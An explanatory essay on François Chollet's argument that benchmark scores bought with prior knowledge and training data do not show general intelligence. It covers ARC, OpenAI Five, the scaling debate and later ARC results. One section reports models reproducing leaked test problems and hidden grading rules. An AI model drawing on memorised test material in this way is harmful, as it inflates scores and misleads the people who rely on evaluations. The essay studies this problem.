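# Chollet's critique of skill benchmarks and scaling in AI

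## Skill, intelligence and generalization in Chollet's account

François Chollet is a French software engineer and AI researcher who wrote Keras, a widely used programming library for deep learning, the branch of AI that trains many-layered neural networks on data. He worked at Google from 2015 to 2024 and co-founded ARC Prize, which began as a prize competition and is now a non-profit foundation. Many AI researchers hoped to build general intelligence but scored their systems on particular tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that such scores alone reveal little about intelligence. He proposed a different definition of intelligence and published a set of puzzles to go with it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC (now ARC-AGI-1).

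A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with known answers, together with a rule for scoring a system's outputs. An image benchmark, for example, might contain thousands of labelled photographs and score a system by the share it labels correctly. Researchers can also have people grade a system's answers, or have a chess program play against rivals, but benchmarks are easy to run, anyone can repeat them, and every system faces the same test. Chollet credits them with much of AI's progress and accepts their use where the task itself is the goal. Someone who wants a program only to play chess should measure how well it plays chess. Chollet objects when people treat that score as evidence that the program could handle tasks other than chess.

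### Two views of intelligence

Chollet traces the habit of scoring AI on tasks to an old disagreement about what intelligence is. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined the field in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if humans did them. On this view, intelligence is a collection of skills, and the field advances one task at a time. Early AI programs fitted this view, as programmers wrote down human know-how as rules and stored human knowledge in databases. Until the mid-1980s, many AI textbooks did not mention learning.

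The rival view defines intelligence as the ability to handle tasks that nobody prepared the machine for. Chollet attributes it to John McCarthy, another founder, but the attribution is loose. The phrase about tasks that machines "have never seen" comes from *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo's 2014 survey of how researchers test AI systems, where he offered it explicitly as a step beyond McCarthy's own definition, "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". McCarthy certainly wanted generality. In a 1971 lecture draft, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he called for a general AI able to tackle any problem that a human can. But he never published that lecture, and in the 1986 text that replaced it, under the same title, he said the key problem was finding a language for writing common-sense knowledge into a database that any program could consult. Chollet acknowledges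 this. The idea he needs, generality through learning, is closer to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that a child's brain resembles a notebook with many blank sheets.

How much progress AI appears to have made depends on which of the two views one takes. Hernández-Orallo wrote that AI had advanced very significantly by Minsky's definition, with machines overtaking people at one task after another, but that by McCarthy's, researchers could not even agree whether machines had become more intelligent in fifty years, and had no instrument that could settle the question. He concluded that specialised systems should be tested on tasks and general systems on abilities. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired, and fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about new problems, which is the kind that interests Chollet.

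### Skill, priors and experience

Chollet distinguishes a system's skill from the priors and experience that produced it. *Skill* is how well the system performs a particular task, averaged over the situations the task can present. *Priors are* the knowledge the system has before it encounters the task, whether from evolution or a programmer. *Experience* is the information about the task that the system then receives through training or practice, counting only what is relevant and new to it. If a learner has grasped a task after ten examples, ninety more of the same add nothing to its experience, but all hundred count for a slower learner that needs them.

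Chollet distinguishes three kinds of priors that humans are born with: reflexes, assumptions about how to learn, and knowledge of the outside world. For a fair comparison, he wants a test to control for the knowledge, such as what makes a thing a single object. He sets reflexes aside as too specific to the human body. He would not control for assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that causes precede effects, because they are part of the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. He admits that the boundary between knowledge and ways of learning is blurry. The brain's machinery for finding its way around a flat space, for example, could count as either.

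*Generalization* is the ability to handle situations that differ from those met before. In machine learning, these situations usually need only be new to the system. For example, an engineer trains a program on labelled images and then counts its errors on images outside that training set. Chollet calls this *system-centric generalization* and points out that it doesn't account for any knowledge the engineer built into the program.

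Chollet gives the example of an engineer who gathers and studies a development set of images, then writes a program that classifies images by fixed, hand-coded rules. The program isn't trained on any images, so even those the engineer used to write the rules count as new to it, and a perfect score on them would pass for generalization. *Developer-aware generalization* avoids this by treating the developer as part of the system, so a situation counts as new only if neither the program nor its developer has encountered it before. Only images outside the development set can then test whether the hand-coded program generalizes. Much of Chollet's critique depends on this definition, because it implies that a score partly reflects what the developers knew.

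### Degrees of generalization

Chollet ranks systems by how much novelty they can handle. Some programs do not generalize at all, because nothing about their task is uncertain. For example, a tic-tac-toe program that has worked through every possible position plays without error, but no position is new to the program or unexpected to its author.

*Local generalization*, which Chollet also calls robustness, means handling new cases of a familiar kind after training on many examples. An image classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs generalizes locally when it correctly labels a new photograph. In his view, machine learning researchers had focused on this form of generalization from the 1950s until the time he was writing.

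A system with *broad generalization*, or flexibility, can handle a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations its makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example, borrowed from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is a household robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. In 2019, Chollet thought even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of this.

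*Extreme generalization* is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. Chollet's only firm example is biological intelligence, in humans and perhaps other intelligent species. Humans also pass the developer-aware version of the test if evolution is treated as the developer, since they routinely handle situations that none of their ancestors faced.

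For testing, the most important distinction is between local and broad generalization. A test of task skill is good enough for local generalization, where developers know in advance how cases will vary, but not for broad generalization, where they do not. A larger test does not necessarily measure broad generalization. Chollet gives the example of CoinRun, a benchmark that tests game-playing programs on levels they have never played. He classes this as local generalization because the levels all belong to the same game and come from a generator that the developers can use themselves. A suite of many different tasks has a similar weakness if the developers know the list beforehand.

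### Intelligence as efficiency within a scope

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how efficiently it gains skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the tasks' *generalization difficulty*. Generalization difficulty is how far a task's solution goes beyond the best solution to its training examples. He also gives the definition a mathematical form. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have anticipated, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. If a test doesn't control for priors and experience, developers can raise a system's skill by adding more of either, without improving the rate at which the system turns them into skill.

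Chollet offers this definition as a target for researchers and accepts that other definitions suit other purposes. For example, one could reasonably care about the energy or computing time a system uses to learn, and he suggests that his measure could include them.

The phrase "over a range of tasks" matters because Chollet denies that any system is intelligent in an absolute sense. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and throwing, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, and human bodies can do many things they didn't evolve to do, such as climb Everest. But they could not function on the surface of Venus. He argues that human thinking is general in the same limited way.

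Chollet's argument appeals partly to the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem. The theorem alone gives him limited support, because it gives equal weight to problems that are pure noise. Hernández-Orallo objects that real problems come from physical laws and living creatures, so one method can beat another across all of them. Chollet grants that the problems of our universe are a special selection, so his case rests mainly on evidence about people. Humans are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a plane, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the crudest rules, which is always to go next to the farthest point. They cope well with puzzles about fitting flat shapes together, less well with solid ones, and hardly at all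 in four dimensions. This ability seems to have evolved for getting around on the ground and to extend somewhat beyond that.

If so, one can compare two systems only on tasks that both can learn, and somebody has to choose the tasks. Chollet chooses the human range and reserves the word *generality* for extreme generalization within it. Hernández-Orallo, by contrast, has worked towards tests that could apply to any person, animal or machine, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single absolute scale of "universal intelligence". Chollet's reason is practical, since human tasks are the only ones that people can at present assess in a meaningful way. He openly accepts that a machine with great powers of learning in some domain remote from human life would get no credit for them.

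### The ARC puzzles

ARC is his attempt to build a test on these principles. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new input and construct the whole output grid, including its height and width. An answer with any wrong cell is marked incorrect. In the 2019 version, a task has 3.3 example pairs on average, grids range from one cell to 30 by 30, and there are ten colours. Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test input, but the limit is now two.

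A very simple task appears in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. All its grids measure two cells by two, and the guide writes colours as numbers, with 0 for the background:

| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| New input | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

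Most people see at once that the coloured cell fills the whole grid, so the answer is four 8s. None of the examples uses colour 8 or has the coloured cell at the bottom right, so a program that had only stored the three pairs could not look up the answer. Real tasks are harder. In one that Chollet prints, a diagonal line travels across the grid and rebounds when it hits a red obstacle. In another, the solver must find the shape that occurs most often.

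Such puzzles still presuppose some knowledge, since nobody can see a line rebound without a notion of what a line or an obstacle is. Chollet limits the priors to *core knowledge*, a theory from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke about the notions with which humans start life. It has four parts:

- **Objects and elementary physics.** Things hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect each other through contact.
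- **Agents and goals.** Some objects act on purpose and take efficient routes to what they want.
- **Numbers and elementary arithmetic.** People can compare, add and subtract small quantities. No quantity in ARC goes much above ten.
- **Elementary geometry and topology.** This covers distance and direction, and whether one thing is inside another.

The restriction is meant to make the test fair. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives written English as an example of what must be left out, because it would handicap an AI system that had not trained on large amounts of text, as well as a person who does not speak the language. It is less certain how well the restriction works, since psychologists have not settled which notions are innate, and Chollet lists his uncertain grasp of them among ARC's weaknesses. He did establish that people can solve the puzzles, but on thin evidence. Three people with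 high IQs worked separately, and each task was solved by at least one of them.

ARC is meant to test broad generalization, so its test tasks have to be new to developers as well as to their programs. Ordinary IQ tests do not meet this requirement. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in IQ tests, but he knew the format and had worked out the abstract solution himself, so Chollet attributes the intelligence to Evans rather than to the program. Chollet made most of the ARC tasks individually because developers could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. Of the original 1,000 tasks, he kept 200 private and released 400 for training and 400 for public evaluation.

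Secrecy also guards against indirect leaks. If developers keep adjusting a program and retain whatever raises its score on the evaluation tasks, the program ends up containing information about those tasks even though nobody has looked at them. ARC Prize warns developers against both looking at the public evaluation tasks and tuning programs to them, but it cannot prevent either. Commercial models are harder to test in secret because a tester usually has to send the tasks to the company's computers. For these models, ARC Prize introduced a separate set of 100 tasks in mid-2024. It calls this set "semi-private" because, as ARC Prize (2025) explains of the equivalent set in ARC-AGI-2, outside companies may have had some exposure to the tasks.

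## How prior knowledge and training data can buy a score

Chollet kept some of his puzzles secret because he believed that developers could buy a high score on almost any task they knew in advance. His argument comes down to five steps:

1. A system's skill at a task depends on its priors, its experience and its ability to generalize.
2. Developers can add priors or experience without improving the ability to generalize.
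3. A high score on a task that the developers knew in advance therefore does not show that the system generalizes.
4. General intelligence requires generalization to tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for.
5. Such a score is therefore not evidence of general intelligence.

The conclusion goes slightly too far, since a score that developers could have reached through prior knowledge or training data may still be weak evidence of generalization. The evidence is stronger when the score would have been harder to reach that way, as in driving. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were too few for a deep learning model to learn to drive a car from examples alone. If a system drove well after far less training, its success would be hard to explain without some real ability to generalize. The argument is strongest for tasks where knowledge or data are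 easy to supply, such as board games and video games.

### Deep Blue and the lookup table

In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess draws on planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a machine would need the same abilities to play well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, without those abilities. It used rules its engineers had written to search through possible moves and replies for the line that would leave it best off against a strong opponent.

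Chollet treats Deep Blue as made up entirely of priors. People can use general abilities to learn chess, but a chess program can take shortcuts that don't require them. In his view, researchers learned how to build a chess program but little about human thought. He compares a hand-written program to a sheet of paper with a proof on it, since in both cases the intelligence belongs to the author.

Chollet acknowledges that by 2019 few people disputed this about hand-written programs. His more controversial claim is that a program can also learn from data without getting any better at generalizing. His example is a hashtable, which stores items so that a program can look them up quickly. Suppose a hashtable holds a vast number of video game situations, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move.

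This program learns and even generalizes locally, because it can act in situations it has not seen before. More data will improve its play, but its rule for judging similarity never changes. With enough data it could play any video game well, yet be no better prepared for a new one. In 2019, Chollet thought the evidence showed that deep learning models were conceptually similar to such a table.

### OpenAI Five

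Chollet's main example of a real system was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities. OpenAI Five learned by playing against copies of itself, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. By then it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI (2019).

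OpenAI's account fits the idea of buying skill rather well. The company had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms, but found that the fundamental improvement it needed was scale. Five had lost to professionals in 2018, after about 10,000 years of play. OpenAI attributes the later victory to eight times as much computing, used for longer training. The developers also supplied priors. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that hand-written rules decided the order in which heroes bought items, and that Five received the state of the game as lists of numbers instead of reading the screen.

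Chollet gives two reasons for thinking Five generalized poorly. One is that it never learned the full game. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes (he says 16). OpenAI had tried training it with up to 25, and its play with the new heroes reached about the level of the top 5 per cent of players, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional standard before the match. This supports his case, because a human professional can take up a new hero without thousands of years of practice.

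His other reason is that, within days, players who were not champions found ways to beat Five reliably. The evidence for this is weaker. Berner and colleagues accepted that one victory over the champions did not prove a broad understanding of the game, so OpenAI let the public play against Five for four days. Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 competitive games, and only 29 of the 3,193 opposing teams beat it. These figures count abandoned games as wins, but excluding those games, Five still won 99.0 per cent.

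One team won ten games in a row. ONE Esports reported that the team relied on "split-pushing", or attacking along several paths at once. According to Vice, players were also pooling what they learned about Five's weaknesses, while Five was no longer learning. The winning team's average rating was 6,500, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, and OpenAI put the top 5 per cent of players at about 5,000 and above. So "reliably" describes only one team's results and doesn't apply to strong players in general.

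Five also cannot have worked much like a literal lookup table. It made about 7.5 decisions a second, so 45,000 years of play contain roughly ten trillion decisions. Each was typically a choice among at least 8,000 actions, so four decisions in a row allow about 4,000 trillion sequences. Many of these lead to nearly the same position, but Five must still have generalized a great deal within Dota 2. It could also play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. Chollet would class this as local generalization, since the game stayed the same. The case supports his claim that champion-level play need not carry over even to the rest of the same game, but it does not show that Five was easy to beat.

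### Language models and familiar tests

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include the questions on public tests. One way to check whether this has raised a model's score is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model scores as well on them. A benchmark called MaxxBench comes close to this. It consists of 89 tasks adapted from a public coding test, with changes to the requirements or the starting code and grading updated to match.

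*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results for two Chinese models on the original and altered tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. Both models kept about four fifths of their original scores. The altered tasks are not exact equivalents, so some of the fall may be because they are harder. Training on similar tasks may also have raised the models' scores on the altered tasks, which this comparison cannot detect.

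Other experiments in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* give more direct evidence that models had been exposed to test material. On a different coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included what appeared to be hidden grading rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. Nothing in the model's instructions or working environment had revealed these rules. The researchers also asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task about harmonizing a melody. Its answer included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, none of which appeared in the task.

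The researchers also tested four "base" models, which have learned from text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in a well-known programming test, along with their official solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6 per cent, and it went from first to last among the four. This drop probably overstates how much the leaks raised its score, since the model might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. Two of the other models lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the effect of leaked questions on scores varies greatly from one developer to another.

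Developers have acknowledged the problem too. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called this widely used coding benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different one.

Skill is still the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal, but Chollet warns that tests often fail to capture what the user wants. Winning models on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, often fit the competition too closely to be used on the real problem behind it. A company that wants an AI system to repair its software has the same reason to worry about the falls on MaxxBench, because its code will differ from the benchmark's.

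### Why chess skill means more in a person

Supporters of AI have long complained that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it, a pattern known as the "AI effect". The writer Pamela McCorduck described how, each time a computer learned to do something new, critics replied that it was not thinking. A person who beat the world chess champion would seem brilliant, so it looks unfair to deny a machine the same credit.

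Chollet argues that chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in people because of what we already know about them. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using a general ability that also lets people learn many other things. But a machine's makers may have built the skill in directly, or given the machine far more practice than any human could get. The researchers who built a chess program showed intelligence in doing so, but it does not follow that the program is intelligent.

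It is therefore not a double standard to admire a human chess champion and remain unimpressed by Deep Blue. Some critics did change their standard, however. In the 1970s many people thought that chess required the whole range of human reasoning, and those of them who later dismissed Deep Blue had changed their minds about what playing chess well proves. On Chollet's account they were right to, because they had been wrong about chess. But a critic who rejects one test after another ought to say what would count as success. Chollet's answer is skill at learning across a broad range of new tasks, and he offers a formula to measure it.

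### The formula

The formula compares what a system achieves with the information it had to work from. In words, it is:

*intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of value × skill × the expected value of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]*

Chollet quantifies these terms using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list of tosses can produce it. One can also measure how long the program must be when it is given other information to start from.

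He treats the solution to a task as a program too, and takes as his reference point the shortest program that performs the task well enough. The terms then mean the following:

- **Priors** are the share of this shortest solution that the system's initial state already provides.
- **Experience** is the share that the training data provide, added up step by step.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share that is still missing if one has the system's initial state and the shortest program that gets every training example right. (Chollet's prose describes it as the share that these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, as his argument requires.)
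- **Skill** is the level of performance that counts as having learned the task.
- **Value** is the weight that the evaluator gives to the task.
- **The expected value** covers the different courses that training might take, weighted by their probability. Courses in which the system never reaches the required skill add nothing.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. In training, −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are "true". That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 with the correct label "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. The simplest rule that fits past examples can therefore leave out information needed for later ones.

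In this example with invented numbers, two systems learn the same task to the same level of skill, and value and skill both equal 1. System A learns from a few examples, while system B receives examples that cover almost every situation it will face.

| | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2.0 |
| System B | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 ÷ 1.0 = 0.05 |

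A's numbers do not quite fit the definitions. A program fitted to the training examples cannot contain more information about the solution than the examples do. If A forgets nothing, and its priors and experience together provide 0.3 of the solution, at least about 0.7 must be missing. Its generalization difficulty should therefore be at least 0.7, which would raise its result to at least 2.3. A can still succeed because it only needs a program that performs well enough, not the shortest solution.

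B's numbers fit, and they show why dense data count for so little. B's priors and experience add up to 3.3 times A's original total, which lowers B's result somewhat. Its low generalization difficulty lowers the result more. That difficulty is only a twelfth of A's because B's examples cover the test so thoroughly that a program fitted to them needs hardly any change. The experience term has less effect because it leaves out examples that teach the learner nothing new.

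### Whether anyone can use it

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system such as Deep Blue or OpenAI Five, because no general method can compute algorithmic complexity. It is not always possible to tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually produce the same string. The logician Yuri Gurevich adds that no method can even guarantee an estimate within a fixed margin of error.

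Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, also notes that the results depend on the programming language. Suppose the missing part of a solution has length 1 and the whole solution has length 100, so that generalization difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million to both lengths, the difficulty becomes almost 1. Gurevich grants that evaluators could avoid this by agreeing on one language with little built-in knowledge, but they still could not compute the lengths.

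Chollet considers it generally impractical to quantify all of a system's priors, meaning what it knows in advance. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, setting a level of skill that all of them can reach, and seeing which gets there with the least experience. This method doesn't require measuring algorithmic complexity, but someone must judge whether the systems' priors are similar enough.

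Chollet presents the formula mainly as a guide, or "North Star", for research and test design. Test designers who follow it would state which priors they assume, limit training data, and avoid tasks for which developers can generate new examples at will. Researchers who want to optimize a system for intelligence would have to use a computable approximation of the formula. Gurevich likewise thinks the mathematics can inspire the approach but is not its foundation.

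He also questions the definition, agreeing that learning skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubting that such a broad idea can be reduced to it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn some things faster than adults, so the definition would seem to imply that human intelligence declines with age. Chen also notes that one student may learn faster at first and another later on, which makes it unclear who is more intelligent. Fixing a level of skill gives an answer in each case, but choosing a different level could change the ranking. Chen wrongly says that Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing, but neither objection depends on that assumption.

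Chollet's critique of benchmarks does not depend on settling the definition of intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence also includes creativity or accumulated knowledge can still agree that developers can use prior knowledge and training data to get a high score on a familiar task. The rest of the argument assumes only that general intelligence includes the ability to handle tasks that nobody prepared the system for.

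## Whether scaling buys only skill or also the ability to learn

Chollet's hashtable example shows that developers can add data without improving a program's ability to generalize, but it doesn't show that this happens when they train a larger language model on more text. Supporters of scaling think it does not, because a model that must predict text on thousands of subjects can't store every case separately and does better by learning methods that work across many cases. With enough variety, they argue, some of these will be methods for learning, which let the model pick up a new task from a few examples. On this view, scaling improves both a model's skill and its ability to learn.

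### The debate with Patel

In June 2024 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made this reply to Chollet at length in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. His best example was Gemini 1.5, a model from Google, where Chollet then worked. After researchers gave it a dictionary and grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, it could translate into that language. Patel said he could not learn Spanish that way. He also pointed out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something new.

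Chollet answered that a language model is a store of small programs. Because its size is fixed, it has to compress what it learns, so it builds each new program from pieces of old ones. To answer a question, the model fetches the program that fits and runs it. Chollet agreed that this produces some generalization, and that larger models learn faster because they have more pieces to reuse. But he denied that a model could put together a new program when no stored one fitted. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine. A system that had learned the general rule would find them all equally easy.

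Chollet assumed that Gemini had found a suitable template in its training data. This explanation is hard to test because one can credit almost any success to a template that nobody has located. Patel complained that Chollet called the same achievement "learning" when a child did it and "memorization" when a model did.

Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to tasks that were truly new to it. ARC was his main evidence that models could not do this. Patel asked whether a model that scored 80 per cent on ARC within a year would put AI on track for general intelligence. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet replied, provided nobody had trained it to anticipate the test. He doubted this would happen. Patel's more optimistic friends agreed that models needed some way to reason or adapt while working on a problem, but expected this to be fairly easy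 to add to a large model, while Chollet thought it was the hard part.

### How to count pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. By Chollet's definitions, what the model learns there counts as priors. This makes a large model look inefficient, because it starts with knowledge from much of the internet and, in 2024, still failed at puzzles that children could solve. Patel objected that people have a long preparation too. Their ancestors evolved over billions of years to deal with objects and space, and children then spend years at school. It is therefore not obvious that pretraining gives a model more of a head start than evolution and a lifetime of learning give a person.

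Chollet answered that language models could not be failing ARC for lack of knowledge. He said that people are born knowing very little about the world but have all the core knowledge they need by the age of four, and that ARC requires nothing more. He estimated that a five-year-old could solve over half the puzzles. Language models have this core knowledge too, along with far more that ARC does not require.

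Evolution gave people ways of learning as well as knowledge, and Chollet counts those ways of learning as part of their intelligence. By the same rule, if pretraining gives a model better ways of learning, those should count as part of its intelligence and not as priors. Settling the dispute therefore requires finding out whether pretraining makes models better at learning, not just deciding what to call it.

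Chollet also no longer limited core knowledge to inborn notions. He said in the debate that people acquire most of it through experience. Patel suggested that playing Pong had helped him recognize a bouncing line, and Chollet replied that bouncing was core knowledge. The more early experience the category includes, the less clearly it separates a child's preparation from a model's.

### Withholding a skill

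In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), Marosi and Antal tested whether training on other material makes a missing skill easier to learn. They trained language models on data including chess games, web text and molecules written as strings of characters, and withheld one skill at a time. In chess, for example, the skill was replying to check. The training data still included complete games, but the model was not trained to predict those replies. They later restored this training and measured how much data the model needed to reach a set standard, compared with a new model of the same size.

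The chess models that had progressed furthest needed less than 1 per cent as much data as a new model, or 3.1 to 7.5 per cent counting a short warm-up with no examples of the skill. In the molecular strings, the skill was writing the digit that closes a ring of atoms. One model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004 before the corrections returned and 0.36 after two training steps.

Larger models, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), gave similar results. Two of them had trained on web text without corrections for the names of capital cities. At their most advanced stage, they needed 1.1 and 1.8 per cent of the data that a new model needed. In another test, the researchers removed 97 per cent of the material on the programming language Rust. When they restored it, the model used 2.1 per cent of the data to make up half of its shortfall in predicting Rust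 terms.

Models needed less data to learn the skill as they improved on the rest of their training data. Marosi and Antal measured this progress by how well a similar model trained on the skill would perform at the same stage. Beyond a certain point, each log-odds unit of progress cut the data needed about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in the molecular strings.

In the 2024 debate, Chollet said that putting more knowledge into a model does not increase its intelligence "one bit". These results appear to contradict him if intelligence is the efficiency of acquiring skill. But he could reply that the models had only gained relevant priors, since a model that knows how chess pieces move already knows most of what it needs to escape check.

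A control experiment partly supports that reply. The researchers created a false rule by scrambling the labels of the correct moves in a fixed way. The true and false rules were about equally hard for new models to learn, but models already trained on chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the false one. Much of the saving in data therefore came from knowledge of chess.

Knowledge of the subject does not explain all of the advanced model's advantage, however. An advanced model needed 12 times as much data to learn a scrambled list of capitals as to learn the true list, while a new model needed 1.3 times as much. Together with the figures of 1.1 and 1.8 per cent, this implies that the advanced model learned the scrambled list with roughly 10 to 17 per cent of the data that a new model needed. Knowing the true capitals could not have helped with the scrambled list, so the model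 presumably benefited from recognizing the names of countries and cities, and perhaps from a better ability to learn pairs of any kind.

The learning could also be narrow. The researchers trained one chess model to answer knight checks, which a player cannot block. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90 in those positions, but fell from 0.39 to 0.35 in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. That looks more like Chollet's store of separate programs than a general understanding of check.

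Chollet's original premise, that developers can add data without improving generalization, still holds. But these experiments count against the stronger claim that more data leaves generalization unchanged, because general training made related skills much easier to learn. The experiments do not show whether general training also helps with an entirely unfamiliar kind of task, because every withheld skill belonged to a subject already covered in the model's training.

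### One factor behind many benchmarks

Supporters of scaling can also point out that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single component accounted for about half the variation in a large collection of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. People's scores on mental tests show a similar pattern. Psychologists call the shared component general intelligence, or *g*, and it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

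A common factor in models' scores could have two causes. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" case, developers work on each skill separately but improve them all at once because customers want models that are good at many things. The scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent case in a second, smaller component of the scores. Claude models did well at tasks that involve operating software but less well at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches the priorities of their developer, Anthropic.

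Release dates also complicate matters, because newer models are better at almost everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model versions with scores on each of twelve benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation the benchmarks shared, and it closely followed release dates. Adjusting for release date lowered this share to 59.6 per cent, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in an earlier set of models seemed to be a proxy for their size.

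Krakauer adds that developers train models on overlapping data and aim at known benchmarks, which is not true of people who take intelligence tests. His own analysis suggests that the common factor weakened when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Its share fell from 92 to 64 per cent, but the second figure comes from only four models.

The common factor is therefore compatible with scale improving generalization, but does not prove it. Epoch AI suggests checking whether the factor also predicts scores on an unusual test that has not leaked into training data. Chollet designed ARC to be such a test, and for several years language models made little progress on it while improving on other benchmarks.

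### ARC-AGI-1 from GPT-3 to o3

The winning program in the first ARC competition, held in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying many combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-3, also released in 2020, scored zero. After four more years of scaling, GPT-4o reached 5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

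Scores rose much faster once systems did more work on each new puzzle. These are results from 2024 on the semi-private set, as given by ARC Prize (2024) and in its o3 announcement:

| System | Approach to each puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answered directly | 5% |
| o1-preview | Reasoned at length before answering | 18% |
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's method | Wrote many programs and tested them | 43% |
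| o3 preview, lower computing | Reasoned at length, 6 samples | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, higher computing | Reasoned at length, 1,024 samples | 87.5% |

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described having GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the hidden rule. He ran them on the example grids and kept those that gave the right outputs. This method solved 50 per cent of a sample of 100 public puzzles. ARC Prize reports that GPT-4o wrote 2,048 programs per puzzle in the version that scored 43 per cent on the semi-private set.

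Greenblatt concluded that GPT-4o did some learning while working on a puzzle. Several thousand random Python programs would almost never include the right one, so the model must have used the examples to make much better guesses. He acknowledged that this learning was far weaker than a person's. Chollet had already said in the debate that letting a model write and run code was a legitimate approach to ARC.

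Other researchers trained a model further on the examples in each puzzle before it answered, a method called test-time training. Jack Cole used it to reach about 35 per cent with a very small model. Chollet told Patel that without it such a model would score 1 or 2 per cent. He also pointed out that Cole had pretrained the model on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles, so preparation also contributed to the result. By the end of 2024, a system using test-time training had scored 53.5 per cent on the private set.

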